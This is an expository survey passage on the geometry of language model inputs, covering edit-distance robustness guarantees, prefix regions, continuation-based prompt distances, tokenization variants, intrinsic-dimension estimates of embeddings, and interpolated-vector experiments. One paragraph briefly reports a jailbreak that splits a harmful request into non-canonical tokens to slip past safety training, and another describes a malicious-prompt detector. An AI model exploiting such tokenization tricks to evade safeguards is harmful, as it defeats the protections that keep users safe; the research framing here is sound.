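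Results elsewhere varied widely. On a set of fake and genuine news articles, one classifier reached 98% accuracy, with 91.33% of articles certified for one edit and 75.33% for two, although the test used only 50 articles. On short film reviews, no classifier had more than 1.83% of reviews certified for two edits. The guarantees also came with lower accuracy. In a separate comparison on film reviews, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% accuracy and no certified texts, while the restricted training gave 63% to 67% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

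These classifiers read individual characters and have a single convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter along the whole text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that their method does not yet cover transformers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Tokenizers add another difficulty because one character edit is not always one token edit. A typing error inside a word can split one token into several, and swapping one token for another can change a dozen characters. A guarantee therefore has to state both its radius and whether that radius counts character edits or token edits. The choice of norm inside the network also affects the network's accuracy and how much of the data can be certified.

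### Regions made of prefixes

A linear region is a set of inputs to which a network applies the same formula. For sequences, we can group prefixes by what may follow them. Under the Myhill–Nerode relation, from formal language theory, two prefixes are equivalent if they allow exactly the same continuations.

Imagine a robot in a corridor of four rooms, numbered from left to right. It starts in room 1, and the only tokens are L and R, for a move to the left or right. A sequence is allowed if the robot never runs into an end wall. The allowed prefixes fall into four regions, one for each room:

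| Region | Example prefixes | Allowed next moves | Is RR allowed next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | the empty prefix, RL | R | yes |
| Room 2 | R, RRL | L, R | yes |
| Room 3 | RR, RLRR | L, R | no |
| Room 4 | RRR | L | no |

These regions have little to do with edit distance. R and RLRLR are four edits apart but lie in the same region, while RL and RR are one edit apart but lie in different regions. Rooms 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, so distinguishing them requires a continuation longer than one move.

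Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show how misleading a test of the next token alone can be. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, and a column is a legal move until it is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Their tests instead compare longer continuations. The compression test takes two prefixes that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Another test takes prefixes that lead to different states and checks whether the model tells them apart.

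Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The models' predicted next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, but the compression score, which is 1 for a perfect model, was 0.10 for a model trained on shortest routes and 0.50 for one trained on random walks. The low scores had practical consequences. When 10% of the shortest-route model's turns were replaced with the legal turn it had rated least likely, only 6% of its routes remained valid, down from 99%. The model trained on random walks withstood detours far better. Language models given puzzles about seating three people showed a similar mismatch. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression score of 0.21.

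To apply the relation to a language model, we have to choose how to turn its probabilities into regions, which the corridor did not require. A language model gives every token some probability, so it allows every continuation after every prefix and has only one region. If we required identical probabilities instead, nearly every prefix would probably form its own region. Vafa and colleagues count a token as allowed if its probability is above a cutoff, 0.01 for the taxi models, and the regions depend on that cutoff. The number of continuations also grows exponentially with their length, so one can only check some of them. For the seating puzzles, they left out one of their measures because approximating it took too much computation. The scores also require a known set of rules that determines the true regions, and ordinary language has none. Grouping prefixes by their most likely next token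 takes much less computation and amounts to dividing up the model's final layer, but it only takes one token of the continuation into account.

### Distances from a model's own continuations

Instead of asking whether two prompts allow exactly the same continuations, we can ask how differently a model rates them. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, turn this into a distance. For a prompt $u$ and a continuation $t$ of $m$ tokens, they let $M_u(t)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of $t$ after $u$. The distance between prompts $u$ and $v$ is

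$$d(u,v) = \mathbb{E}_t\,\bigl|\log M_u(t) - \log M_v(t)\bigr|,$$

where half of the continuations $t$ come from each prompt. To estimate it, they sample $n$ continuations of $u$ and $n$ of $v$, score all $2n$ after both prompts, and average the absolute differences. If a continuation's tokens are all twice as likely after $u$ as after $v$, it contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

This distance can be small even when the edit distance between two sentences is large. "The man used a sword to slice a plastic bottle" and "A man sliced a plastic bottle with a sword" have a different word order, but a model assigns similar probabilities to the same continuations of each. Liu and colleagues report that the distances agree well with human judgements of similarity and work better than other methods that need neither extra training nor special prompts. Comparing only the next token works much worse,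 because common words such as "The" are likely after almost anything.

Sampling 10 to 20 continuations per prompt is reportedly enough to approximate distances between prompts, so a single comparison takes little compute. But comparing all pairs among 1,000 prompts, with 20 continuations each, requires generating 20,000 continuations and scoring each one after every prompt, for a total of 20 million scores.

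The analyst chooses the number and maximum length of the continuations, and also the formula, since Liu and colleagues note that other distance functions would work. The choice of formula affects whether the result is a metric. Suppose that after three prompts the model can only continue with a single "yes" or "no", and that "yes" has probability 0.5 after the first, 0.1 after the second and 0.001 after the third. The formula gives a distance of 0.89 from the first to the second, 0.33 from the second to the third, and 2.08 from the first to the third. The first two distances add up to 1.22, which is less than the direct distance of 2.08, so the formula violates the triangle inequality and is not a metric. Adding up the absolute differences in probability would avoid this, but it would give little weight to the difference between probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 for a rare continuation.

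The distance also depends on the model. Two prompts at distance zero under one model cannot be distinguished by how that model continues them, but they may be a nonzero distance apart under another.

### One text, many token sequences

All of these constructions treat different token sequences as different points, but different sequences can spell the same text. The Llama 2 tokenizer splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" also spell it. The split that the tokenizer produces is called the canonical tokenization. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count 52 tokenizations of this word and more than $10^{267}$ of their abstract.

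The two splits of "Tokens" are the same text, but they are two edits apart as token sequences. Some of the 1,005,120 neighbours of a GPT-2 prompt are also non-canonical, meaning that the tokenizer would split the same text differently. Models sometimes generate such sequences. Geh and colleagues found that longer outputs were more likely to contain a non-canonical split, and that these splits occurred mostly in code and in languages other than English.

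If we want each text to be a single point, its probability should be the sum over all its tokenizations. Geh and colleagues prove that computing this sum is #P-hard and that finding the most likely tokenization is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely for either. Their sampled estimates suggest that the canonical tokenization usually accounts for nearly all of the probability, but Google's Gemma gives the canonical split of "Hypnopaturist" 0.04% of the word's probability and another split 99.48%.

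Merging the tokenizations of a text into one point also assumes that the model treats them alike. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) calls this property tokenization invariance. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested it on 20 benchmarks, mostly in English, by splitting the same questions either randomly into finer tokens or into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi ran similar tests in 27 languages on six tasks. The table shows how much of its normal score each model lost on average.

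| Test | Model | Loss, random split | Loss, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost about twice as much in the multilingual test, though the two tests differ in their tasks and how they sample splits. Ghosh and Jyothi found the largest effects in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. These models are all small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

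Every model in the table had been instruction-tuned, or trained to answer requests. Models without that training, when given text split into single characters, produced text such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues argue that both kinds of model mistake an unusual split for misspelled text, but only the untuned ones imitate the misspellings. So even a model that answers correctly may not treat the two token sequences as the same input.

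Unusual splits can also help. Zheng and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting long numbers from 36.5% to 70.2% by grouping the digits in threes from the right instead of from the left.

Average losses are also a poor guide to the worst case. Ghosh and Jyothi cite earlier work in which attackers got a harmful English request past a model's safety training by searching for a different way to split it into tokens, without changing a character of the text. An edit-distance guarantee defined on text would not cover this attack, because the attacked text is at distance zero from the original. Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning a model on varied splits of English text made it more robust in other languages as well as English.

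## Measurements of where token embeddings lie

A model's embedding table determines a distance between every pair of tokens, about 1.26 billion pairs for GPT-2. Anyone with the model's weights can compute these distances, and several researchers have used them to study whether the tokens lie on a manifold.

However, any finite set of points lies on some manifold. For example, one smooth curve, which is a one-dimensional manifold, can pass through all 50,257 of GPT-2's token embeddings. The curve would have to bend very sharply to reach them all, so the claim that tokens lie on a manifold is only informative if we limit how sharply the manifold can bend.

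### Dimension from counting neighbours

We can estimate the local dimension around a token by counting the tokens inside a ball centered on it as the ball grows. If the tokens are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius doubles the count. On a plane the count quadruples, and on a $d$-dimensional surface it grows by a factor of $2^d$. A graph of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius is then a straight line with slope $d$, so the slope estimates the local dimension. For the token "#" in GPT-2, Robinson and colleagues measured a slope of about 53, which means that a ball with a 1% larger radius contains about 69% more tokens.

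*The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) plotted such curves for GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Many of the curves had bends, and their slopes varied greatly between tokens. In GPT-2, tokens containing a digit had a median dimension of 15.8, compared with 498 for the rest. In the other two models, nearly half of the tokens with digits were isolated from all other tokens, although there were only 44 such tokens in one model and 31 in the other.

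They concluded that the tokens form a stratified manifold, which is made of pieces of different dimensions joined together, like a sheet of paper with a thread attached. They based this on the visible bends and the spread of slopes, and did not run a formal test. The slopes also depended on the range of radii, which they adjusted to suit the curves.

### A statistical test at each token

In 2025, Robinson and colleagues replaced this inspection with a hypothesis test, run separately at each token. The null hypothesis is that the token's neighbourhood belongs to a smooth manifold that doesn't bend too sharply. They express the limit on bending through the manifold's reach, the largest distance within which every point off the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has a reach of 5, and a tighter curve has a smaller reach. At radii below the reach, the slope should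 stay constant, so a statistically significant change in slope rejects the null hypothesis.

A second null hypothesis allows a thickened manifold, which the paper calls a fibre bundle. A long, narrow strip of paper is an example. Small balls fit inside the strip, so the count grows with the square of the radius, but balls wider than the strip can only grow along its length, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. The hypothesis allows the slope to fall in this way as the radius grows, but not to rise.

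The table gives the number of tokens at which each hypothesis failed, and the median estimated dimension with the first and third quartiles in brackets.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected | Dimension, smaller radii | Dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 (20–531) | 14 (8–32) |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 (4,096–4,096) | 11 (8–14) |
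| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 (9–220) | 6 (5–9) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 (2–235) | 5 (2–145) |

A rejection means that the neighbourhood either has a singularity, such as a sharp point or a pinch, or bends more sharply than the assumed reach allows. The test cannot distinguish between these two cases. Robinson and colleagues set the reach by looking at the curves of a random sample of tokens. Passing the test does not show that a token lies on a manifold. The 2025 paper claims less than the 2024 one, because evidence that a neighbourhood is not smooth does not establish that it is stratified.

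The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at about one token in a thousand, using a p-value threshold of 0.001. If the null hypothesis were true everywhere, unadjusted p-values would produce about 50 rejections in each of the two larger vocabularies and 32 in each of the smaller ones, which is close to the totals in the table. Robinson and colleagues describe their smallest p-values as accounting for multiple testing. If the individual p-values they list are not adjusted this way, a standard Bonferroni correction at the 5% level leaves only seven rejections across the four models: two in GPT-2, three in Llemma-7B and one in each of the others.

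One genuine rejection shows that a table does not fit the null hypothesis, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the totals, but the interpretation of individual tokens does. Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B have identical vocabularies, yet their lists of irregular tokens share no readable entries. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to training, though lists made up largely of false alarms would also differ. They suggest that words with several meanings, such as "affect" and "monitor", cause some of the irregularities, but many ordinary English words have several meanings.

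They also expect prompts that contain irregular tokens to get less stable answers, but leave testing this to future work. To support this expectation, they prove that under certain conditions a generic transformer embeds the space of token sequences in its outputs, so any singularities remain there. When the dimensions are measured at smaller radii, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B meet the conditions, but GPT-2 and Llemma-7B do not. For a finite set of sequences, however, an embedding in this sense is just a map that sends different sequences to different outputs, so the proof is not evidence about how stable the answers are.

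### A vocabulary is not a sample

The tests treat token embeddings as a sample from an underlying surface. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are its entire vocabulary, so no one can draw another token to check whether its embedding lies on that surface.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, point out that the true dimension of such a set is zero. One standard definition of the dimension at a point $x$ is

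$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \downarrow 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r},$$

where $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the points that lie within distance $r$ of $x$. If a token's nearest neighbour is 1.2 away, then every smaller ball contains exactly one token. The numerator stops changing while $\log r$ goes to minus infinity, so the limit is zero. Any other value must come from balls large enough to include neighbours, and it depends on which balls we use. For Llemma-7B, the median for tokens without digits was 10.5 in the 2024 paper. The 2025 paper gives medians of 4,096 and 11 for the whole vocabulary, depending on the radius. (The value of 4,096 is the full size of the embedding space, so it is probably a ceiling for curves too steep to measure.)

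With a true sample, we could collect more points and check whether the dimension estimate settles as the balls shrink. Schulte and Rügamer show that common estimators approach the true dimension only as the number of points grows without limit. The median estimate for GPT-2 at larger radii is 14 dimensions. Halving the spacing between points on a 14-dimensional surface takes $2^{14}$ = 16,384 times as many points, so GPT-2 would need a vocabulary of about 823 million tokens, and a model trained with that vocabulary would have a different embedding table.

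Uneven spacing between tokens can also change the slope, and Robinson and colleagues assumed in 2024 that tokens are spread roughly uniformly over their surface. For example, a flat plane could have one token per unit of area, plus a cluster of 1,000 tokens with a radius of 0.1 units, centred 5 units from the point where we measure. A ball of radius 4.9 around that point would contain about 75 tokens, and one of radius 5.1 would contain about 1,082. The log-log slope between these radii would be about 67, even though the plane has two dimensions and no curvature. Tokens with related meanings do cluster, so a change in slope may reflect how crowded a region is instead of what shape it has.

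Treating the table as a sample makes more sense if the question is about training. For example, we could train many models to test whether training tends to place tokens along smooth surfaces, whatever the vocabulary. The four existing tables give little evidence that it does, since Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B have very different dimensions at smaller radii even though they have the same vocabulary.

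Other measurements are meaningful even if token embeddings don't lie on a surface. Lee and colleagues took a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours in GPT-2 medium and counted how many perpendicular directions account for 95% of their variance. Tokens with low counts tended to have neighbours with related meanings, while tokens with high counts had less coherent neighbours. Changing the number of neighbours or the percentage changed the counts but not this pattern. Lee and colleagues call the count an intrinsic dimension, but it is meaningful simply as a description of those 1,200 points.

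An embedding table can therefore show that tokens are irregularly spaced, that some are isolated, and that neighbours spread out in more directions around some tokens than around others. But it doesn't determine the model's output at points between tokens, where two models with the same table can differ as much as $f$ and $g$ do.

### Recovering the arrangement from outputs

The arrangement of the tokens can be detected in a model's output. In *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025) gave Llemma-7B each of its 32,016 tokens as a separate query. In the main version of the experiment, they collected 30 response tokens for each query and estimated the three highest probabilities at each position. The resulting 90 numbers served as the queried token's new coordinates.

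They prove that, for generic models and measurements, such coordinates recover the token space up to homeomorphism, a one-to-one map that is continuous in both directions but need not preserve distances. The theorem assumes that the tokens lie inside some smooth manifold of dimension $d$ and requires more than $2d$ measurements. They took $d$ to be at most 28, so 90 measurements were enough.

This guarantee adds almost nothing for the tokens alone. Every function on isolated points is continuous, so any one-to-one pairing of two sets of 32,016 isolated points is a homeomorphism. The theorem is more informative about the surrounding manifold, but the queries included only real tokens and no other points on that manifold.

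In the experiment, Robinson and colleagues estimated local dimensions from the new coordinates and compared them with those from the actual table. The two broadly agreed at larger radii, where the table's dimensions are low, and tokens that are isolated in the table also tended to have unusually low dimensions in the new coordinates. The responses therefore reflect something about how the embeddings are arranged. But dimension was the only topological property they checked, and quite different arrangements can have the same local dimensions.

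### Shells around the mean

High-dimensional spaces can also produce patterns that look like a discovery about language. mwatkins (2023), in *Mapping the semantic void*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined GPT-J, an open model with a 4,096-dimensional embedding space. According to *Mapping the semantic void*, the token embeddings occupy the intersection of two hyperspherical shells, each a thin layer around the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. (The post also describes how GPT-J responded to vectors that belong to no token.)

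Random points do the same. Suppose that each of the 4,096 coordinates comes independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A point's distance from the mean is then about

$$\sqrt{4096}\,\sigma = 64\sigma,$$

with a standard deviation of only about $0.7\sigma$. Nearly all of the points therefore lie between $62\sigma$ and $66\sigma$ from the mean, and almost none are anywhere near it. Measured from any other fixed point, the distances are also tightly concentrated, so a single Gaussian cloud lies in the intersection of two shells as well. The shells are real, but they are no evidence that training arranged the tokens in any particular way.

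The same effect distorts estimates of dimension. In a Gaussian cloud of 32,016 such points, increasing the radius of a ball around a typical point by about 1.5% raises the number of neighbours inside it from 10 to 1,000. The slope of log count against log radius, which serves as an estimate of dimension, is roughly 300 over that range, although the cloud has 4,096 dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer found that two common estimators based on nearest-neighbour distances also underestimate high dimensions, and that the error grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

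### Hidden states are a different set of points

Many studies of "embeddings" measure vectors from later layers, which are called hidden states or contextual embeddings. A hidden state depends on the words before it, and in some models on those after it, as well as on the token itself. In GPT-2, the first position can have at most 50,257 different hidden states at a given layer, the second about 2.5 billion, and the third about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$. For any maximum text length, the set of hidden states is still finite, and Schulte and Rügamer note that its dimension is still zero. But researchers can keep adding texts to see whether an estimate settles, which they can't do with a fixed vocabulary.

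*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the dimension of the cloud of points formed by a text's hidden states at each layer, using ratios of distances between neighbouring points. It covers 2,244 texts, each cut to 1,024 tokens, and four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The estimate peaked in the early to middle layers. Shuffling a text's tokens raised the peak, and texts that the model predicted less well had higher estimates.

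The estimated dimension depends heavily on which hidden states are included, so any claim about it has to specify them. Viswanathan and colleagues got values of around 10 for the tokens of a single text. Studies that use the last hidden state from each of many texts typically get around 40, and in one of those studies shuffling lowered the dimension. The method assumes that points are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, which Viswanathan and colleagues found to be approximately true for up to about 20 neighbours.

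Schulte and Rügamer doubt that such estimates track dimension at all. They ran 10,000 prompts through three models of similar size and also found that the estimate rose in the early layers. But a layer that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor cannot raise the true dimension of a set, and transformer layers meet this condition when their inputs are bounded. Their explanation is that the hidden states move apart. Suppose that a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.1. An estimator that uses just these two gives

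$$\frac{1}{\log(1.1/1)} \approx 10.5.$$

If both distances grow by 1, the estimate becomes $1/\log(2.1/2) \approx 20.5$. Schulte and Rügamer found that near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts in the early layers. They also found that the estimates closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions, which they consider a better interpretation of the estimates.

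These estimates can help separate two kinds of text even if they are not the dimension of a manifold. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise malicious prompts from the estimates at each layer of Llama 3 8B. It was right 90% to 94% of the time on three datasets, compared with 53% to 80% for Llama Guard, a model built to screen prompts. Its accuracy was lower on short prompts, and fell to 60% on one dataset for prompts of 100 to 200 tokens.

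In *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small network to compress each of BERT's ninth-layer hidden states from 768 numbers to 64. From the network's derivatives at each token, they computed a 64 by 64 matrix that describes how the network stretches the space there. They then averaged each sentence's matrices with a method designed for curved spaces and used the result to classify the sentence.

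This method worked better than ordinary averaging of the hidden states on three tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On a fourth, which Konior and colleagues chose because the sentences alone should not reveal the answer, it correctly stayed at chance. But the method also beat ordinary averaging when the small network had random weights, and training that network added only 1.7 to 2.2 points of AUC, a score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They therefore attribute the basic gain to the way they average and not to any learned manifold. When they restricted the calculation to an estimated manifold of hidden states, the results stayed the same or got worse. The geometry also belongs to the added network, whereas a pullback metric for exploring a language model's inputs would come from the language model itself.

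## Experiments that feed models vectors between token embeddings

Experimenters can test how a model responds to a vector that matches no token's embedding by substituting it for one token's embedding in a text prompt. Ordinary pretrained models usually respond with fluent text. Researchers disagree about whether the models treat a vector between two tokens as a blend, as one of the two tokens, or as something new.

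### Asking GPT-J for definitions

The early experiments are now mostly of historical interest. *Mapping the semantic void*, a 2023 post on GPT-J's embeddings, grew out of an attempt to remove information about a word's first letter from its embedding. Small changes to the embedding of "hatred" left GPT-J's definition of the word intact. Larger changes turned the definition into "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Moving an embedding far enough in a random direction had a similar effect.

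The author, mwatkins, then sampled 100 random vectors at each of 112 distances from the mean token embedding and had GPT-J complete the phrase "A typical definition of" for each one. The distances ran from about 0.02 to 22,000, while nearly all real tokens lie about 1 from the mean. The definitions changed with distance in a regular way. At the mean, GPT-J's definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". At distance 1, the main themes were still groups, along with power and states of being. From about 2 to 200, many definitions described small, round or sharp objects, or holes. Beyond 500, nearly all were about groups again. *Mapping the semantic void* suggests that this pattern might be a crude ontology, a basic scheme of what kinds of things exist.

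The results also depended on the prompt's wording. When "According to the dictionary" replaced "A typical definition", about 90% of the definitions at distance 0.1 were "to be" or "to become", and groups appeared only at larger distances.

Readers of the post proposed LayerNorm as a simpler explanation. GPT-J applies it before a layer reads the residual stream, so the layer responds to a vector's direction and hardly at all to its length. The mean embedding is 1.72 from the origin, so the direction of any vector within 0.1 of it differs by at most about 3.3 degrees, and the first layer receives nearly the same input for all of these vectors. Very long vectors cause a different problem because the layers' additions barely change their direction. If the input vector has length 1,000, the later layers read something close to the raw input.

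LayerNorm would also explain why mwatkins found no such bands when measuring distance from the origin. Vectors only 0.05 from the origin produced definitions as varied as vectors about 1.7 from the mean did. LayerNorm magnifies short vectors much more than long ones, so a tiny vector in a random direction can affect the first layer about as much as a longer one.

mwatkins at first found the LayerNorm explanation plausible but later doubted it, because GPT-J still answered "A person who is a member of a group" when the prompt had nothing between the quotation marks. This result seems compatible with the explanation, however. It suggests that group membership is GPT-J's default answer when the prompt gives it nothing to define, and LayerNorm would explain why so many different vectors give it nothing to define. If so, the bands reveal little about an ontology.

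*Mapping the semantic void II*, the follow-up post, drew a ray from the mean embedding through the embedding of each of ten ordinary words. Along the "broccoli" ray, GPT-J defined vectors as a vegetable or plant at distances from about 0.53 to 145. Just below that range, at 0.512, it defined the vector as a member of the British Royal Family. The wide range of vegetable and plant definitions is again consistent with LayerNorm, because moving outwards along a ray changes a vector's direction less and less.

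The follow-up also divided the line between each pair of words into ten steps. From "radio" to "laundry", GPT-J described broadcasting for the first half of the line, then a place where people buy or sell things at 60% and "a place where clothes are washed" at 70%. For most pairs the definition switched about halfway, and zooming in on several pairs showed what the post calls "a hard border". There were exceptions, such as a vector between "Laos" and "trumpet" that GPT-J defined as an instrument of the trumpet family from the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia.

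These borders may look sharper than they are because GPT-J always chose its most likely next token. If the probability of "a place where" rose smoothly from 49% to 51%, the printed definition would still change all at once. We have to look at the probabilities to tell whether a change is gradual or sudden.

### From "apples" to "bananas"

Marro and colleagues did record the probabilities. They moved a vector in a straight line from the embedding of "apples" to that of "bananas" and inserted it into several questions. When asked whether the fruit is red, Llama 3 shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no" along the line. When asked whether the thing is a fruit, it answered "yes" all along the line. The vectors also worked grammatically. When the prompt was "Alice bought some" followed by the vector, the model continued the sentence as it would for any food.

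To check whether the midpoint happened to act like a third token, such as "pears", Marro and colleagues asked the models to repeat the word. Only tokens related to apples or bananas reached a high probability.

The most surprising result came from asking the models for the fruit's most common colour. The answer was red near "apples" and yellow near "bananas", but in between, Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral answered green, and Gemma 2 partly did. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models contain knowledge of a fruit between the two whose colour is neither red nor yellow. Llama 2 and Phi 3, the other two models tested, did not show this effect.

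A larger test used 50 pairs of objects and four yes/no questions about each pair, with 40 steps along each line. Interpolation requires both versions of the question to have the same number of tokens, so only 59% of the cases could be used. The abruptness of each change was scored as the curve's steepest slope divided by its total range. If position on the line runs from 0 to 1, a change at a constant rate scores 1 and a jump within a single step scores about 40. The average score was 6.2, and the models ranged from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi 3. An S-shaped logistic curve with a score of 6.2 goes from 10% to 90% of its range in about 18% of the line, so the typical change was continuous but far from even. The average is only a rough guide, because when both objects have the same answer, the total range is small and minor fluctuations can produce a high score.

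They also checked whether the probability of "yes" or "no" stayed between its values at the two ends of the line. In 21% of cases it left that range by at least 0.05 at some point, most often for Llama 3 (32%) and least often for Gemma 2 (10%). Marro and colleagues argue that simple interpolation cannot explain these cases. Some of them may occur simply because the model becomes more likely to produce something other than "yes" or "no", which can lower both probabilities together.

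Another test interpolated between the embeddings of logical operators, such as AND and OR. When one statement is true and the other false, AND gives false and OR gives true. Vectors between the two embeddings acted like "fuzzy" operators, with intermediate probabilities for each answer. However, the models often got the ordinary operators wrong, so this is weak evidence that they had learned anything about logic between AND and OR.

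Marro and colleagues also tried a different kind of continuous input, in which a token keeps its embedding but has a *duration* of less than one. A token with duration 0.5 gets half its usual weight in attention, and the tokens after it move half a position closer. The researchers gave Llama 3 a sentence with the word "apple" four times, shortened the four tokens together, and asked how many fruits the sentence mentions. As the duration fell, the most likely answer went from 4 down to 1. Across 200 counting tasks and six models, the number of different answers that were most likely at some duration averaged 74% of the number of repetitions. It would have averaged 26% if the answer had never changed.

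They take this as evidence against a discrete interpretation of language models. But part of the result follows from the arithmetic of attention. Apart from small differences in position, four identical tokens with duration 1/4 contribute as much to attention as one ordinary token, so the model receives almost the same input as for a sentence with one apple. Only the durations that match no whole number of apples produce new inputs, and for those the answers changed gradually from one number to the next.

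### How much of a mixture survives inside the network

*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) reports much less smooth behavior in newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. It is a single-author preprint from September 2026 and is still under review.

Backour first took three words with obvious colours, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", fed the models a mixture of them in place of a word, and asked what colour it is. If a model treated half "blood" and a quarter each of the others as a mixture, it would answer red 50% of the time, and green and blue 25% each. Averaged over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question, the answer was 99.5% red. Backour then tested 325 mixtures, arranged in a triangular grid with 25 points along each side, to cover the full range of possible weights. Nearly all of them gave one almost pure colour, with narrow borders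 between the three colours.

These percentages alone do not show that the network discards the weaker words. A model computes a score for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Suppose that for each word alone, the right colour leads the other two by 10 points, which gives it a probability of 99.99%. If the network mixed the scores in exactly the requested proportions, red would have 5 points and green and blue 2.5 each, and the probability of red would be

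$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5} + 2e^{2.5}} \approx 86\%.$$

With a lead of 24 points, it would be 99.5%. The softmax can therefore make a faithful mixture look like a collapsed one.

For this reason, Backour also measures the hidden states, before the softmax. Take a mixture with weight $w$ on one word and $1-w$ on another, and let $h(w)$ be the hidden state it produces. The recovered weight is

$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\langle h(w)-h(0),\, h(1)-h(0)\rangle}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}.$$

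This is how far $h(w)$ has moved along the straight line from one word's hidden state to the other's. For example, if $h(0)$ is (0, 0), $h(1)$ is (4, 0) and $h(0.3)$ is (0.4, 1), then

$$\alpha(0.3) = \frac{0.4 \times 4 + 1 \times 0}{16} = 0.1,$$

so a requested weight of 30% has shrunk to 10%. The second coordinate makes no difference, because the formula ignores any movement sideways from the line.

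A score called CALIB summarises the errors over all weights. It is 1 if the recovered weight always equals the requested one, and 0 if it jumps from 0 to 1 at the halfway point. For evenly spaced weights, such a jump has an average error of 1/4, so

$$\mathrm{CALIB} = 1 - 4 \times (\text{average error}),$$

and an average error of 0.1 gives a score of 0.6.

The test set has 1,000 questions, each asked about two words with different answers, such as whether granite and cotton are hard or soft. Backour kept only questions that every trained model answered correctly at least half the time for each word alone. The controls for each trained model were five untrained models with the same architecture and random weights.

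| Model | Trained | Untrained copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 | 0.481 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 | 0.290 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.227 | 0.581 | 0.354 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 | 0.409 |

The scores are for the final layer. Qwen3.5-27B's score of 0.130 corresponds to an average error of about 0.22, close to the 0.25 of a complete jump, while its untrained copies had an average error of about 0.10. In both families, larger models distorted mixtures more. Part of this trend comes from architecture, since the untrained copies also got worse with size. But the trained models' scores fell faster, except between the two largest Qwen models, where the difference in score was the same for trained and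 untrained versions.

In Qwen3.5-4B, distortion increased steadily with depth, as the score fell from 0.820 after the first layer to 0.507 a quarter of the way through and 0.332 at the end. Its untrained copies started at 0.696, rose to 0.873 and ended at 0.732. The first trained layer therefore preserved mixtures better than a random one, and the trained model's greater distortion arose in later layers. Gemma-4-E4B reached its lowest score, 0.385, a quarter of the way through and partly recovered to 0.475 by the end.

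The comparison with random weights is strong evidence that training causes much of the collapse, but, as Backour acknowledges, it doesn't show which aspect of training is responsible. The choice of questions may also affect the result. Each question has two opposite answers, and the models had to be fairly confident of both, so training had rewarded them for separating the two words sharply. Mixtures of near-synonyms might collapse less.

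### Feedback as a second cause of collapse

All the experiments so far insert a vector once, but some reasoning methods do it at every step. A reasoning model normally writes out intermediate steps as text before it answers. During those steps, a method called Soft Thinking replaces each chosen token with an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, and feeds that average back in as the next input. This is meant to let the model follow several lines of reasoning at once.

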